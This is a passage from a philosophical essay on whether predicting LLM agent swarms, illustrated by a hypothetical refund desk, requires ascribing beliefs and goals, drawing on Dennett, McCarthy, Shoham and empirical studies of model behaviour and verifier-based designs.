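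The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models for their similar scores on a public ranking. They built one version of the code with no error recovery and another with self-checks, checkpoints and the ability to return to an earlier state. This design is likely to make the models' effect small and the code's effect large. It suits their argument, which is about comparisons between leading models, and they do not present the ratio of 7.8 as universal. Dan and colleagues used three working coding tools unmodified, with models that differed more.

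The result depends heavily on which models are included. On Wang and colleagues' record-search tasks, changing the code produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when they included all five models, but 1.45 times as much when they included only the three main models.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between versions of the code. Three of these reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200. Their experiment supports the large effect of the code much better than it supports the reversals.

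The remaining 65% in the study by Dan and colleagues includes both luck and models' consistent weaknesses at certain tasks. They counted only one attempt for each combination of task, model and code, so they can't separate the two. The 32% for the task is probably the most useful number for the refund desk's engineer. To predict what will happen to one claim, she should first find out what kind of claim it is.

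### Which decisions the code makes

The code matters most when the important decisions are written into it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues showed this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) with ComtradeBench, a test in which a system downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable source, removes duplicates and submits the result. In the original version, the code handled failed downloads, duplicates, page numbers and submission. Seven models, from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5, produced identical submissions in all five trials. Anyone who had read the code could have predicted the result without knowing which model was in use.

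The researchers then left these decisions to the models. Four models still got everything right in all five trials, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two scored 0. The task and data source had not changed, but to predict the score, the engineer would now need to know which model was used.

Anyone predicting the system's success would need to know the model's behavior in some detail. In 30 further runs, GPT-4o's success depended on whether it changed a mistaken request for page 0. It did so in all 14 runs that succeeded and in none of the 16 that failed. The code shows that a request for page 0 won't work, but not how often GPT-4o will try another number.

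## The argument that design predictions rest on ascribed beliefs and goals

Without those 30 runs, an engineer could still have guessed what GPT-4o would do. She might have reasoned that anyone who asks for page 0 and sees it fail will try page 1 next. People predict each other this way. She would have been treating the model as something that wants the trade records and has noticed its mistake, and her guess would have been right in just under half of the runs.

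An argument built from Dennett's ideas concludes that in new cases she has no real alternative:

1. A design-stance prediction assumes that each part will perform its task.
2. We describe the tasks of component models in terms of meaning, as in "decide whether the claim is valid".
3. For a message unlike any that someone has tested, we can work out what a component will output only by asking what would be reasonable, given the message and the component's instructions.
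4. To ask this is to ascribe information and goals to the component.

So when we predict from a swarm's design how it will handle a new message, we rely on the information and goals we ascribe to its components. The design stance toward the refund desk would then depend on the intentional stance. Predictions about the 100-euro limit would be an exception, because the limit doesn't depend on the models.

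Premise 1 is Dennett's own account of the design stance. Premise 2 is also hard to deny. "The lamp came in pieces" and "All I found in the box was broken glass" express the same complaint with almost no words in common, and adding the word "not" to a message can turn a valid claim into an invalid one, so nobody could write the checker's task as a rule about characters.

Dennett argues that possessing information, in the sense needed for prediction, is already like believing. If he is right, the engineer can't avoid premise 4 by saying that she ascribes information rather than beliefs to the checker. He imagines a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English. The sheikh has the information on his shelves, but nobody could predict his actions from it. The checker's prompt likewise contains the refund policy, but to predict a verdict from the policy, the engineer has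 to assume that the checker can use it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the word "only" in premise 3. Taken strictly, the premise is false, because the engineer could send the message to the checker and see what comes back, or in principle work through every multiplication. It has to mean that she has no other way to *predict* the output without producing it. Even then, statistical forecasts from past cases are a serious alternative to ascribing beliefs and goals.

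### Loans of intelligence

Dennett thought that theorists of behaviour often ascribe intelligence without admitting it. Whenever a theorist calls something in a brain or a machine a signal, a message or a command, there must also be something that can read, understand or obey it. Dennett calls this taking out a *loan of intelligence*. He writes that "there a little man is concealed" until the theorist repays the loan by showing how parts that understand nothing could do the same job.

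The refund desk's code is full of such words, including `message`, `label` and `verdict`. Some of them are easy to explain without assuming any intelligence. When the code reaches `verdict == "approve"`, the computer compares two strings of characters, which circuits can do without any understanding of refunds. But nobody can yet explain the checker's reading of the customer's message in this way, because nobody knows how the model recognises that a claim is invalid.

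### Predictions that hide an ascription

The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to do without such loans. He wanted laws that connect physical stimuli with bodily responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. His main tool was the Skinner box, in which an animal such as a rat learns to press a bar for a reward.

Dennett argued that these experiments still depend on ascribed beliefs and goals but conceal them. He imagines a mathematician strapped into a box so that he can move only his head. A card in front of him reads "How much is seven times five?", and he can reach two buttons, marked "35" and "34". After a few electric shocks, a voice orders him to answer. Dennett predicts that he will usually press "35" with his forehead, even without training. The prediction mentions only marks, sounds and movements, but it works because the mathematician knows the answer, has every reason to give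 it, and has only one sensible way to do so in the box.

Moving the equipment exposes the hidden assumption. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. A law about movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and poke at the air, but people expect it to take a fifth step and press the bar.

An engineer builds something similar when she restricts a model to a fixed list of answers. The checker can output only "approve" or "reject", so she could state a regularity without any mental terms: when the message contains "never arrived" and the order record has no delivery date, the output is "approve". Suppose she then changes the list so that "B" means approve and "A" means reject. The old regularity doesn't predict a "B", but she will still expect one for the missing parcel, because she was relying on the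 meaning of the verdict all along.

Dennett also considers a behaviourist who describes responses by their effects on the world. Suppose we train someone to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If he had learned to pick the picture that is actually longer, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, would not fool him. It does, so we have to predict his choices from how things seem to him. An order record with the wrong delivery date can mislead the checker at the refund desk in the same way, so we should expect the checker to go by the record and not by what happened to the parcel.

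This second argument is weaker than the one about the bar. If someone holds a candle next to a thermostat, the heating goes off even though the room is cold. We can explain this using the temperature at the sensor, without asking how the room seems to the thermostat. In the same way, the engineer can use the text that reached the checker to predict the effect of a wrong delivery date.

The moved bar shows that an expectation about meaning can lie behind a regularity about strings, but some regularities in language models have no sensible interpretation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that an irrelevant name or favourite colour in the prompt could change a model's test scores, which nobody could have predicted by asking what a reasonable respondent would do.

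### One belief and sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a large test that in effect varied the threshold for a decision. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. For every case, each model answered 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on that likelihood.

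Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number `z` between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers to a case. Twelve of the decisions came in three forms that should lead to the same choice. One form told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold `t`. Another offered a bet that won `r` points if the answer was yes and lost one point if it was no. The third said that missing a "yes" was `r` times as bad as a false alarm. The bet is worth taking when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

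```
z × r > (1 - z) × 1,   which means   z > 1 / (r + 1)
```

A model with a degree of belief of 25% should therefore accept the bet when `r` is 4, because the threshold is 20%, and refuse it when `r` is 2, because the threshold is 33%.

For the most capable models, a value of `z` inferred from some answers predicted the others well. The concordance, which measures how often the predictions put answers in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

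In a harder test, the researchers fitted their formula to two of the three forms and used it to predict answers to the third:

```
logit(probability of acting) = a + b × (logit(z) - logit(t))
```

Here `logit(p)` is the logarithm of `p / (1 - p)`, and `a` and `b` are the same for every form. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate even when the subject was also new.

This is the best evidence for premise 3 because the predictor has no past answers to the new form of question, so she works out `t`, the point at which acting becomes the better choice, from the payoffs. To do that, she asks what would be reasonable for something with that belief and that goal. The decisions also resemble the checker's, since each is a single choice about a yes-or-no question.

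The method worked much less well for weaker models. They often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was framed as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. An engineer who asks what it would be reasonable to do will therefore predict some component models better than others, and she can't tell from the prompt which kind she has.

The results show that the ascription is useful, but not that it is necessary. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise calls the intentional stance toward language models often helpful in practice, but warns that their beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context. Smolin and Wilder measured one source of this instability in two models. When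 a model reasoned in writing before stating a probability, about half of the variation in its answers to the same case depended on which reasoning it happened to produce. So an engineer who correctly infers what the checker "believes" about a claim in one run can't assume that it will believe the same thing in the next.

### Parts as clever as the whole

Dennett proposed a way to repay "loans of intelligence", meaning intelligence that an explanation assumes but doesn't explain. In a passage from his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, which Dennett (2008) quotes in *Competition in the brain*, a programmer wants a computer that understands questions in English. She first divides the computer into subsystems with tasks such as evaluating, remembering and overseeing. Each subsystem is a *homunculus*, a little man who needs some intelligence to do his job. She then divides each homunculus into several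 less clever ones, and so on. Eventually, the homunculi only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, so a machine can replace them and the design no longer assumes any unexplained intelligence.

This view is called *homuncular functionalism*, a name that Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, credit to the philosopher William Lycan. It requires the parts to be less clever each time the system is broken down further, because parts as intelligent as the whole would leave its intelligence unexplained.

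A swarm usually fails this requirement at the first step, just as the refund desk did poorly by Cummins's similar standard. The desk's diagram looks like the programmer's first chart, but the model that acts as the checker could probably do the whole job by itself. Dividing the desk into three roles therefore doesn't reduce the intelligence that the explanation takes for granted. It may even increase it, because the desk now needs three components that can read English when one might have been enough.

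One level down, the model consists of additions and multiplications, which machines can certainly do. But engineers have no chart that breaks "decide whether the claim is valid" into simpler and simpler tasks until it reaches those operations. In a swarm, the step from parts that need intelligence to parts that don't happens all at once, inside the model.

In 2008 Dennett still thought his picture was basically right, but he regretted the words "committee" and "machine" because they suggested an orderly office. He had come to think that brain cells compete for energy, raw materials and influence, and that he had stopped dividing homunculi at least one step too early. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he placed the first truly mindless parts inside the neuron, among its proteins.

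Gessell and De Brigard argue that this revision causes more trouble than Dennett noticed. If neurons also need the intentional stance, a description that works up from what neurons "want" may not match one that works down from what people do. For example, a network of neurons might predict whether some property is present, but that property may not appear in a psychologist's account of memory.

The competition in Dennett's revised picture has no counterpart at the refund desk, since the checker and the drafter don't compete for electricity. The mismatch might have a counterpart, because even if researchers work out what the parts of a language model do, those parts may not correspond to steps such as "read the policy" and "compare it with the claim". An engineer who imagines such steps inside the checker may predict its verdicts correctly and still be wrong about how it produces them.

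### Whether a prediction has to repay the loan

A psychologist who wants to explain intelligence has to explain any intelligent reader the theory includes, but an engineer who only wants to predict whether the desk will pay doesn't have to. Dennett makes the same allowance for game theory and economics, which predict what people will do by assuming that they choose well and leave it to psychology to explain how they manage it. The checker's unexplained intelligence is therefore no reason to distrust an intentional prediction of its verdict.

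It gives no support to premise 3 either. The loan shows that nobody has fully explained the desk's competence, not that everyone who predicts the desk has to borrow. Dennett describes how a predictor can stop borrowing. We begin by assuming that a person or a machine is rational, and we make exceptions as we discover its flaws. With enough exceptions the assumption becomes useless, and we rely instead on the patterns we have observed. His example is an asylum attendant whose patient compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant no longer asks what would be reasonable for the patient to do. Dennett calls this way of predicting a kind of design stance.

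The refund desk's engineer could do the same. If she had noticed that the checker approves nearly every claim that mentions a child, she could predict that it would approve the lamp claim without considering whether approval makes sense. Premise 3 is plausible only when she knows of no such pattern.

Borrowing also limits what a successful prediction can show. Dennett points out that an intentional prediction assumes nothing in particular about how a system works inside, so its success can't confirm any account of the inside. Suppose the engineer predicts that the checker will reject the lamp claim because the lamp arrived intact, and the checker does reject it. It may still have done so because the customer suggested half the price. The engineer would find out only when another customer suggested a price for something that had arrived broken.

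### How engineers think about their agents

People who build swarms often describe them in mental terms. In their account of the company's research system, Anthropic's engineers give "Think like your agents" as their first principle for writing prompts, and say that good prompting depends on an accurate mental model of the agent. They report that subagents "misinterpreted the task" when the instructions were vague, and that agents struggle to judge how much effort a question deserves. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of failure modes includes not recognising that a task is complete.

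The engineers relied less on ascribing beliefs and goals than the slogan suggests. They built simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools and watched the agents work step by step. They saw agents keep searching when they already had enough results, write overly long queries or pick the wrong tools. A "mental model" here is the engineer's picture of how the agent behaves, and it could be a list of habits.

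We can also describe the failures without mental terms. A subagent that "misinterpreted the task" searched for something the lead agent didn't need. A component that "didn't recognise" that the task was complete continued after the answer had appeared in the log. But the mental description can suggest a remedy that the plainer one doesn't. If a colleague misinterprets a task, we explain it more clearly, and the engineers similarly tried clearer instructions.

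The developers ran tests to find out whether a remedy worked. About 20 typical queries were enough at first, because a small change to a prompt could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. Human testers also found behaviour that nobody would have predicted by imagining what a sensible researcher would do. The early agents consistently chose web pages written to rank high in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. In another case, an agent tried a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrote its description, and later agents then finished their tasks in 40% less time.

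One of Anthropic's practices does depend on agents behaving sensibly. When a tool fails, the system notifies the agent and lets it adapt, so the engineers did not have to specify the right response to each possible failure. They report that this "works surprisingly well", and the word "surprisingly" suggests that they had not confidently predicted it. They also kept ordinary safeguards in the code, such as automatic retries.

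Is the mental vocabulary necessary, then, or only convenient? McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, put the question in its sharpest form. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, imagined having the complete listing of a program. Anyone could then work out its behaviour by simulating it, without any concept of belief. He still saw six reasons to ascribe beliefs to it:

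- We often can't observe the program's current state directly, and a belief may be the simplest way to express what we do know about it.
- A simulation might be a billion times too slow, or we might not know enough about the program's surroundings to run one.
- Beliefs may support general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- Beliefs may be easier to understand than the listing.
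- Beliefs may be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with finding faults.
- A difference in beliefs may be the best way to describe how two programs differ.

McCarthy's example is a shared computer that will not run one user's program. Perhaps the system "believes" that the program has just run, or that the user has exhausted his quota. A technician can test these guesses while knowing very little about how the system works internally.

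All six reasons concern the limits of what people can know and calculate. McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities was perhaps never logically required, even for humans. Some of his reasons apply to the refund desk more than others. Speed is not a problem, since the engineer can run the checker on the lamp message within seconds. The designer's intentions are less help than usual, because nobody designed the process by which the model reaches a verdict. General statements are needed much more, because the engineer wants to know how the desk will treat messages that customers haven't written yet, and she can't run the checker on those.

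The way engineers talk therefore supports a modest version of premise 3. Ascribing beliefs and goals is a quick way to form expectations about new cases and get ideas for better prompts. But the engineers rely on tests, which suggests that they don't treat those expectations as dependable predictions.

### A calculator has no beliefs

Suppose someone types 7,319 × 4,582 into a pocket calculator. We can predict that it will display 33,535,658, even if nobody has entered this calculation before and we know nothing about the circuits. We describe the calculator's task in terms of meaning, because its buttons stand for numbers, and we predict its output by working out the right answer. Yet it seems absurd to say that we have ascribed beliefs and goals to it, and if we haven't, premise 4 is false.

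A defender of the argument could accept the absurd conclusion that predictions about a calculator rest on ascribed beliefs. Dennett's prediction that most mathematicians will answer "thirty-five" uses the same arithmetic, and he counts it as intentional. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but only three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He considered this legitimate but unnecessary, since people understand thermostats well without it. This defence preserves premise 4 but makes it trivial, because if predictions about a calculator rest on ascribed beliefs, it is neither surprising nor troubling that predictions about a swarm do too.

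A better defence is that the calculator and the checker differ. The rules of multiplication completely determine the answer, so we never have to ask what the calculator is trying to achieve. To predict the payment for the lamp that the neighbour's child broke, we had to choose between a clerk who only wants to apply the policy and one who also wants to keep customers, and the prediction depended on which goals we chose.

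This defence works for the lamp, but it concedes many other cases. Suppose the policy grants a full refund for any parcel that never arrived, and a customer describes a missing parcel in words nobody has used before. The engineer can apply the policy herself, as she would do a sum, and predict that the checker will approve. "What would be reasonable" in premise 3 covers both what a rule requires and what someone with certain aims would do. The question ascribes goals to the component only in the second sense.

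The defender might object that applying a refund policy takes understanding, whereas a machine can multiply by rote, because someone has to recognise that "I'm still waiting for it" means the parcel never arrived. But the engineer does this understanding herself when she makes the prediction. She assumes only that the checker's verdict will match hers. That is a large assumption, and she may want evidence for it, but she can make it without deciding whether the checker understands the message.

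### Is the intentional stance a kind of design stance?

The argument seems damaging because it makes the design stance depend on the intentional stance. But in his short notes *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy suggested that the intentional stance may itself be an example of the design stance. A system that has to reach goals with limited information and computing power needs states that work like beliefs. On this view, someone who ascribes a belief is describing a functional part, like a doctor who says that the stomach digests food.

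If McCarthy is right, the four premises could all be true without making design predictions any less legitimate. The engineer who imagines a clerk would be using a coarse description of the checker's design.

Dennett can reply that only the intentional stance assumes an optimal design, and that this affects predictions at the refund desk. An engineer who knows that the checker tends to wrongly approve claims for damage by guests will predict the next such mistake, while someone who assumes the checker acts like an ideal clerk will miss it.

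McCarthy also questioned how sharply the stances differ. Dennett had held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. McCarthy answered that someone who sees an alarm clock running slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. People's mistakes, too, can often be predicted from their false beliefs. He also doubted that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals. An engineer might find it useful to say that the checker has the wrong delivery date without supposing that it wants anything.

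In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) writes that Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, and she reverses the order. The argument at issue follows Dennett by resting functions on beliefs and goals. If Millikan is right, a belief counts as a belief because of the function that selection gave it, and functions need no support from beliefs. Her account doesn't help anyone predict the lamp claim, but it shows that premises about prediction can't settle whether function or belief is more fundamental.

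### Beliefs that are data structures

McCarthy went further in a 1990 draft, *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, and proposed designing mental states. A designer would first decide which states would be useful for a machine to have, then build them as data structures, which are organised records in its memory. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, worked out a way of programming along these lines.

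The computer scientist Yoav Shoham defines an agent as anything whose state a programmer chooses to view as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. The program stores each in a precisely defined form. A belief record specifies who believes what, and when. A commitment record also specifies to whom the agent owes the action, and a decision is a commitment to oneself. Each agent repeatedly reads its new messages, updates its beliefs and commitments according to the program's rules, and then carries out the commitments that are due. An agent may never hold contradictory beliefs, and it keeps a belief until it learns something that contradicts it.

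In Shoham's example, a welding robot has promised to weld ten car bodies for a worker, Alfred. When six are still left, his colleague Brenda asks it to commit to welding four of hers. The robot refuses because this would conflict with its promise. Anyone who can read the robot's records and rules can predict the refusal. The prediction mentions a commitment, but it comes entirely from the design stance. Shoham assumes only that his agents' beliefs, commitments and capabilities are consistent with one another, not that the agents act in their own interests.

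So ascribing beliefs to a machine can simply mean reporting what its design contains. But Shoham didn't want programmers to use mental terms loosely. Describing a light switch as a helpful agent that passes on current whenever it believes we want light gains nothing, because everyone understands switches. If the labels were arbitrary, he writes, one might as well call a part "F112" as "belief". He therefore sets three conditions for using a mental term. There must be a precise theory of the mental state that roughly fits the everyday meaning, the part of the machine must demonstrably obey the theory, and the theory must be of real use in analysing or designing the machine.

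The number `z` in Smolin and Wilder's experiment meets some of these conditions. Decision theory provides the precise theory, and `z` is useful because it predicts answers to new forms of question. But the strongest models' answers fit the theory only approximately, and the weaker models' answers fit it poorly. The researchers inferred `z` from these answers and did not identify any part of the models that stores it.

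Some swarms do store something like Shoham's records. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which keep their plans and observations as ordinary sentences and use them to decide what to do, can have beliefs and desires on many philosophical accounts, and that their "language of thought" is English. In Anthropic's research system, for example, the lead agent saves its plan to a memory outside the model, because the system truncates the model's input if it exceeds 200,000 tokens. An engineer can open the memory and read what the agent intends to do next.

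The stored plan is as easy to read as the robot's commitments, but it is a less reliable guide to what will happen. Shoham's agents run on an *interpreter*, a program that follows fixed rules to carry out every commitment when it falls due. In Anthropic's system, a language model reads the plan and produces the next step, and a model may not follow written instructions. ChatDev, for example, was told in writing not to use a fixed list of words and used one anyway. If the lead agent's plan includes "check the supplier's figures", the engineer still has to predict what the model will do when it reads those words.

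## Predicting components without ascribing beliefs

An engineer who wants to know what a model will do with the instruction "check the supplier's figures" can imagine how a sensible researcher would follow it. If the argument from ascription is right, this is her only way to predict how a component will handle a new case. She might instead write a check into the code that works whatever the model outputs, measure how often the model goes wrong on different kinds of input, or set the system's rules so that the components' individual choices hardly affect the result.

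How useful each one is depends on what she wants to predict. At the refund desk, that could be a limit that holds in every run (100 euros), a rate (the share of valid claims paid), or the outcome of a single unusual case (the lamp that a neighbour's child broke).

### Checks that work whatever the model outputs

The 100-euro limit would hold even if the drafter picked its sums at random. Proof checkers give a similar guarantee for much harder material. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. By 2026, language models were writing Lean proofs of new results in research mathematics. Mathematicians can rely on such a proof without deciding whether the model understood the theorem.

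They still have to read the theorem, because the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Similarly, the refund desk's code can't check whether the shop meant its limit to be in euros or pounds.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes building whole systems around such checks. In this design, a language model proposes a plan and external critics test it. If a critic finds a fault, the code prompts the model again, either with just "try again" or with a list of the errors. The system returns a plan only when every critic that tests correctness has accepted it. The paper recommends using models in this way "without ascribing to them any planning or verification abilities". *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) similarly advises treating a model's outputs as possible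 answers that an external verifier must check.

Kambhampati and colleagues report results for three kinds of planning problem, with a program called VAL as the critic. In Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the system found a correct plan for 82% of problems within 15 rounds. In Logistics it reached 70%. In a version of Blocks World that disguised the names of the actions and objects, it reached only about 10%, although the disguise makes no difference to conventional planning programs. Every plan VAL accepted, including those for the disguised version, was correct according to VAL's description of the problem.

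Logicians call a system *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it finds a solution whenever there is one. In this design, soundness comes from the critics, while completeness depends on what the model happens to propose. If each proposal is correct with probability `p`, independently of the others, then

```
P(at least one correct proposal in n attempts) = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

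With 15 attempts, this gives 79% if `p` is 0.1, 10% if `p` is 0.007, and 0% if `p` is 0. The critic's code doesn't contain `p`, so the engineer can learn from it that any accepted plan will work, but not whether to expect one.

These percentages come from models of 2023 and 2024. Today's models plan long pieces of work for themselves, so the paper's claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. The point about soundness still holds, because a sound critic gives the same guarantee however strong the model is. An engineer who replaces the model does have to measure error rates again.

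The refund desk's checker is a language model that sometimes approves wrong sums, so it is not a sound critic. Giving the drafter more attempts could therefore do harm. Suppose the drafter keeps proposing wrong sums for some claim, and the checker approves each one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, whereas with a sound critic it would be zero.

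The engineer could add some sound checks in code, for example that a refund does not exceed the price paid and that no order is refunded twice. In a travel-planning test, Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models could write the code for several critics. This need not weaken the guarantee, because a person can read the code before relying on it. But code cannot determine from a customer's message who broke the lamp.

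External checks therefore support predictions like the 100-euro limit. They also guarantee that in each case, if the desk pays, the payment will be within the limits. But to predict how likely the desk is to pay at all, the engineer needs to know how its components behave.

### Predicting mistakes

An error profile fits what Dennett called "a species of design stance", because it relies on observed habits and doesn't assume rationality. He imagined a creature that makes a simple logical inference correctly on some subjects but not others. We would list the subjects on which it makes the inference instead of crediting it with the general rule. The checker's error profile likewise lists missing parcels and broken lamps separately. Dennett thought predictions based on such habits were more reliable than intentional ones.

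The philosopher Stephen Stich argues in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that we can stop assuming that people are rational and still ascribe beliefs to them. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. The customer would naturally conclude that the boy isn't good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. The customer still assumes that the boy has beliefs and goals, and people evidently understand mistakes this way all the time.

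Dennett considered adjusting his theory to permit some irrationality, but he had doubts. He compared the adjustment to a chess rule under which a game with no more than `k` illegal moves counts as legal. Stich replies that ideal rationality was the wrong standard to begin with. On his account, we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves. We easily understand mistakes we could imagine making, but when a person's mistakes become too strange, we begin to doubt that they have ordinary beliefs.

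He illustrates this with Otto, who has memorised a list of emergency rules, including one to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. Nobody would accept the excuse that he saw the light and knew the rule but it never occurred to him to act on it. We would look for a hidden motive. Yet language models sometimes fail in this way, as ChatDev's did with the Wordle request. An engineer would probably learn more from counting how often this happens than from looking for a motive.

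If Stich is right, imagining a fallible clerk will help the engineer predict some of the checker's mistakes, such as overlooking a date in a long order record. She will need measurements to predict errors that no clerk she can imagine would make, such as those a favourite colour causes in a model's arithmetic.

### What a record of tests can support

*Grounds for Trust* (2018), by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, defends relying on track records for computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. According to their *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in trusting a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, tests of whether the results hold under small changes, the record of earlier successes and failures, and experts' knowledge.

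Most of this can also be done for the refund desk. The engineer can validate the checker against claims that staff have judged, reword messages to see whether the verdicts change, and count past errors in the logs. Verification is harder because nobody has equations for a refund verdict, whereas the builders of a climate simulation can check whether the program solves their equations correctly.

Reliability is also a reason to trust a verdict, which is not quite the same as being able to predict it. If the checker gives the right verdict on 95% of missing parcels, the engineer can predict its next verdict with 95% confidence, but only after working out the right verdict herself.

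Suppose she wants evidence that the checker wrongly approves at most 2% of invalid claims about missing parcels. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 150 tests would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%, so testing 150 invalid claims and finding no wrong approvals would give her fairly good evidence. The forecast for MAKER, the swarm that solved the Towers of Hanoi, relied on the same kind of sampling. Both inferences require future cases to come from the same mix as the tested ones, so they give error rates only for familiar kinds of input.

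### Predicting success on a single question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular new question correctly. They wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with descriptions and examples of every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

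GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing test sets. On a sample of these questions, the average correlation between its ratings and those agreed on by five people was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's *ability* on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. In the paper's simplest example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can predict that it will fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and the system's ability on that scale is only 2.

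To make the predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each language model. Each program took a question's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and output the probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared these programs with one that used *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and with a small language model they trained to predict success from the full text. The table gives each method's average AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model answered correctly received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

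| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Embeddings of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| Full text, read by a trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |

For the "new tasks" column, Zhou and colleagues left entire tasks out of the training data. When they left out whole test sets, the score for the ratings fell to 0.75. The probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new test sets. In contrast, a model's overall accuracy gives every question the same probability, so it can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

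The 15 models, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so an engineer would have to run the questions again for a current model. That takes much less work than redesigning the method, because the ratings describe the questions and so stay the same. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the propensities of AI systems, describes the demands as what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly.

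This method gives a probability for a single question that nobody has tried, not just a rate for a large group, and that is close to what the engineer wanted for the lamp. But it predicts only whether an answer will be right. That is enough for the checker if she knows the right verdict, because there are only two. It isn't enough to predict the drafter's answer, because there are many wrong sums it could give. The method also doesn't help with the lamp until the shop has decided what its policy requires there.

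Predicting with the scales does not require ascribing beliefs, because the trained program receives only numbers. Its predictions would stay the same if the scales were renamed "scale 1" to "scale 18" after the rating. The scales do have a link to ascription. Zhou and colleagues trace the idea behind them to folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary of being "smart" or "shy", and one scale is about recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. The names matter when GPT-4o rates the questions and when people want to understand a failure.

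### Markets of random traders

Dennett claimed that economic prediction is intentional, even when economists disguise it. He thought it succeeded because people are close to ideal operators in a marketplace. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published simulations that cast doubt on this explanation.

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes an experiment in which Gode and Sunder first had twelve students trade through computers. Six were sellers, each with a private cost for every unit, and six were buyers, each with a private value. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and a trade took place when a buyer's bid met a seller's price. Economic theory predicted prices of 82 to 86 dollars, and the students soon traded close to that range. Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with twelve copies of a one-line program. Each seller's program generated a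 random asking price between its cost and 200 dollars, and each buyer's program generated a random bid between 0 and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and were not programmed to maximise anything.

Economists measure the *efficiency* of such a market as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. Efficiency was around 99% for the random programs, virtually the same as for the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a software error that would explain this, but none of the errors they found changed the result.

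*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives a small example of what the rules contribute. Five buyers' values are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers' costs are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The largest possible gain is 9 + 5 + 1 = 15, from three trades that match 10 with 1, 8 with 3, and 6 with 5. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, all five pairs trade and each gains only 1. Nobody loses money, but efficiency is only 5/15, or 33%.

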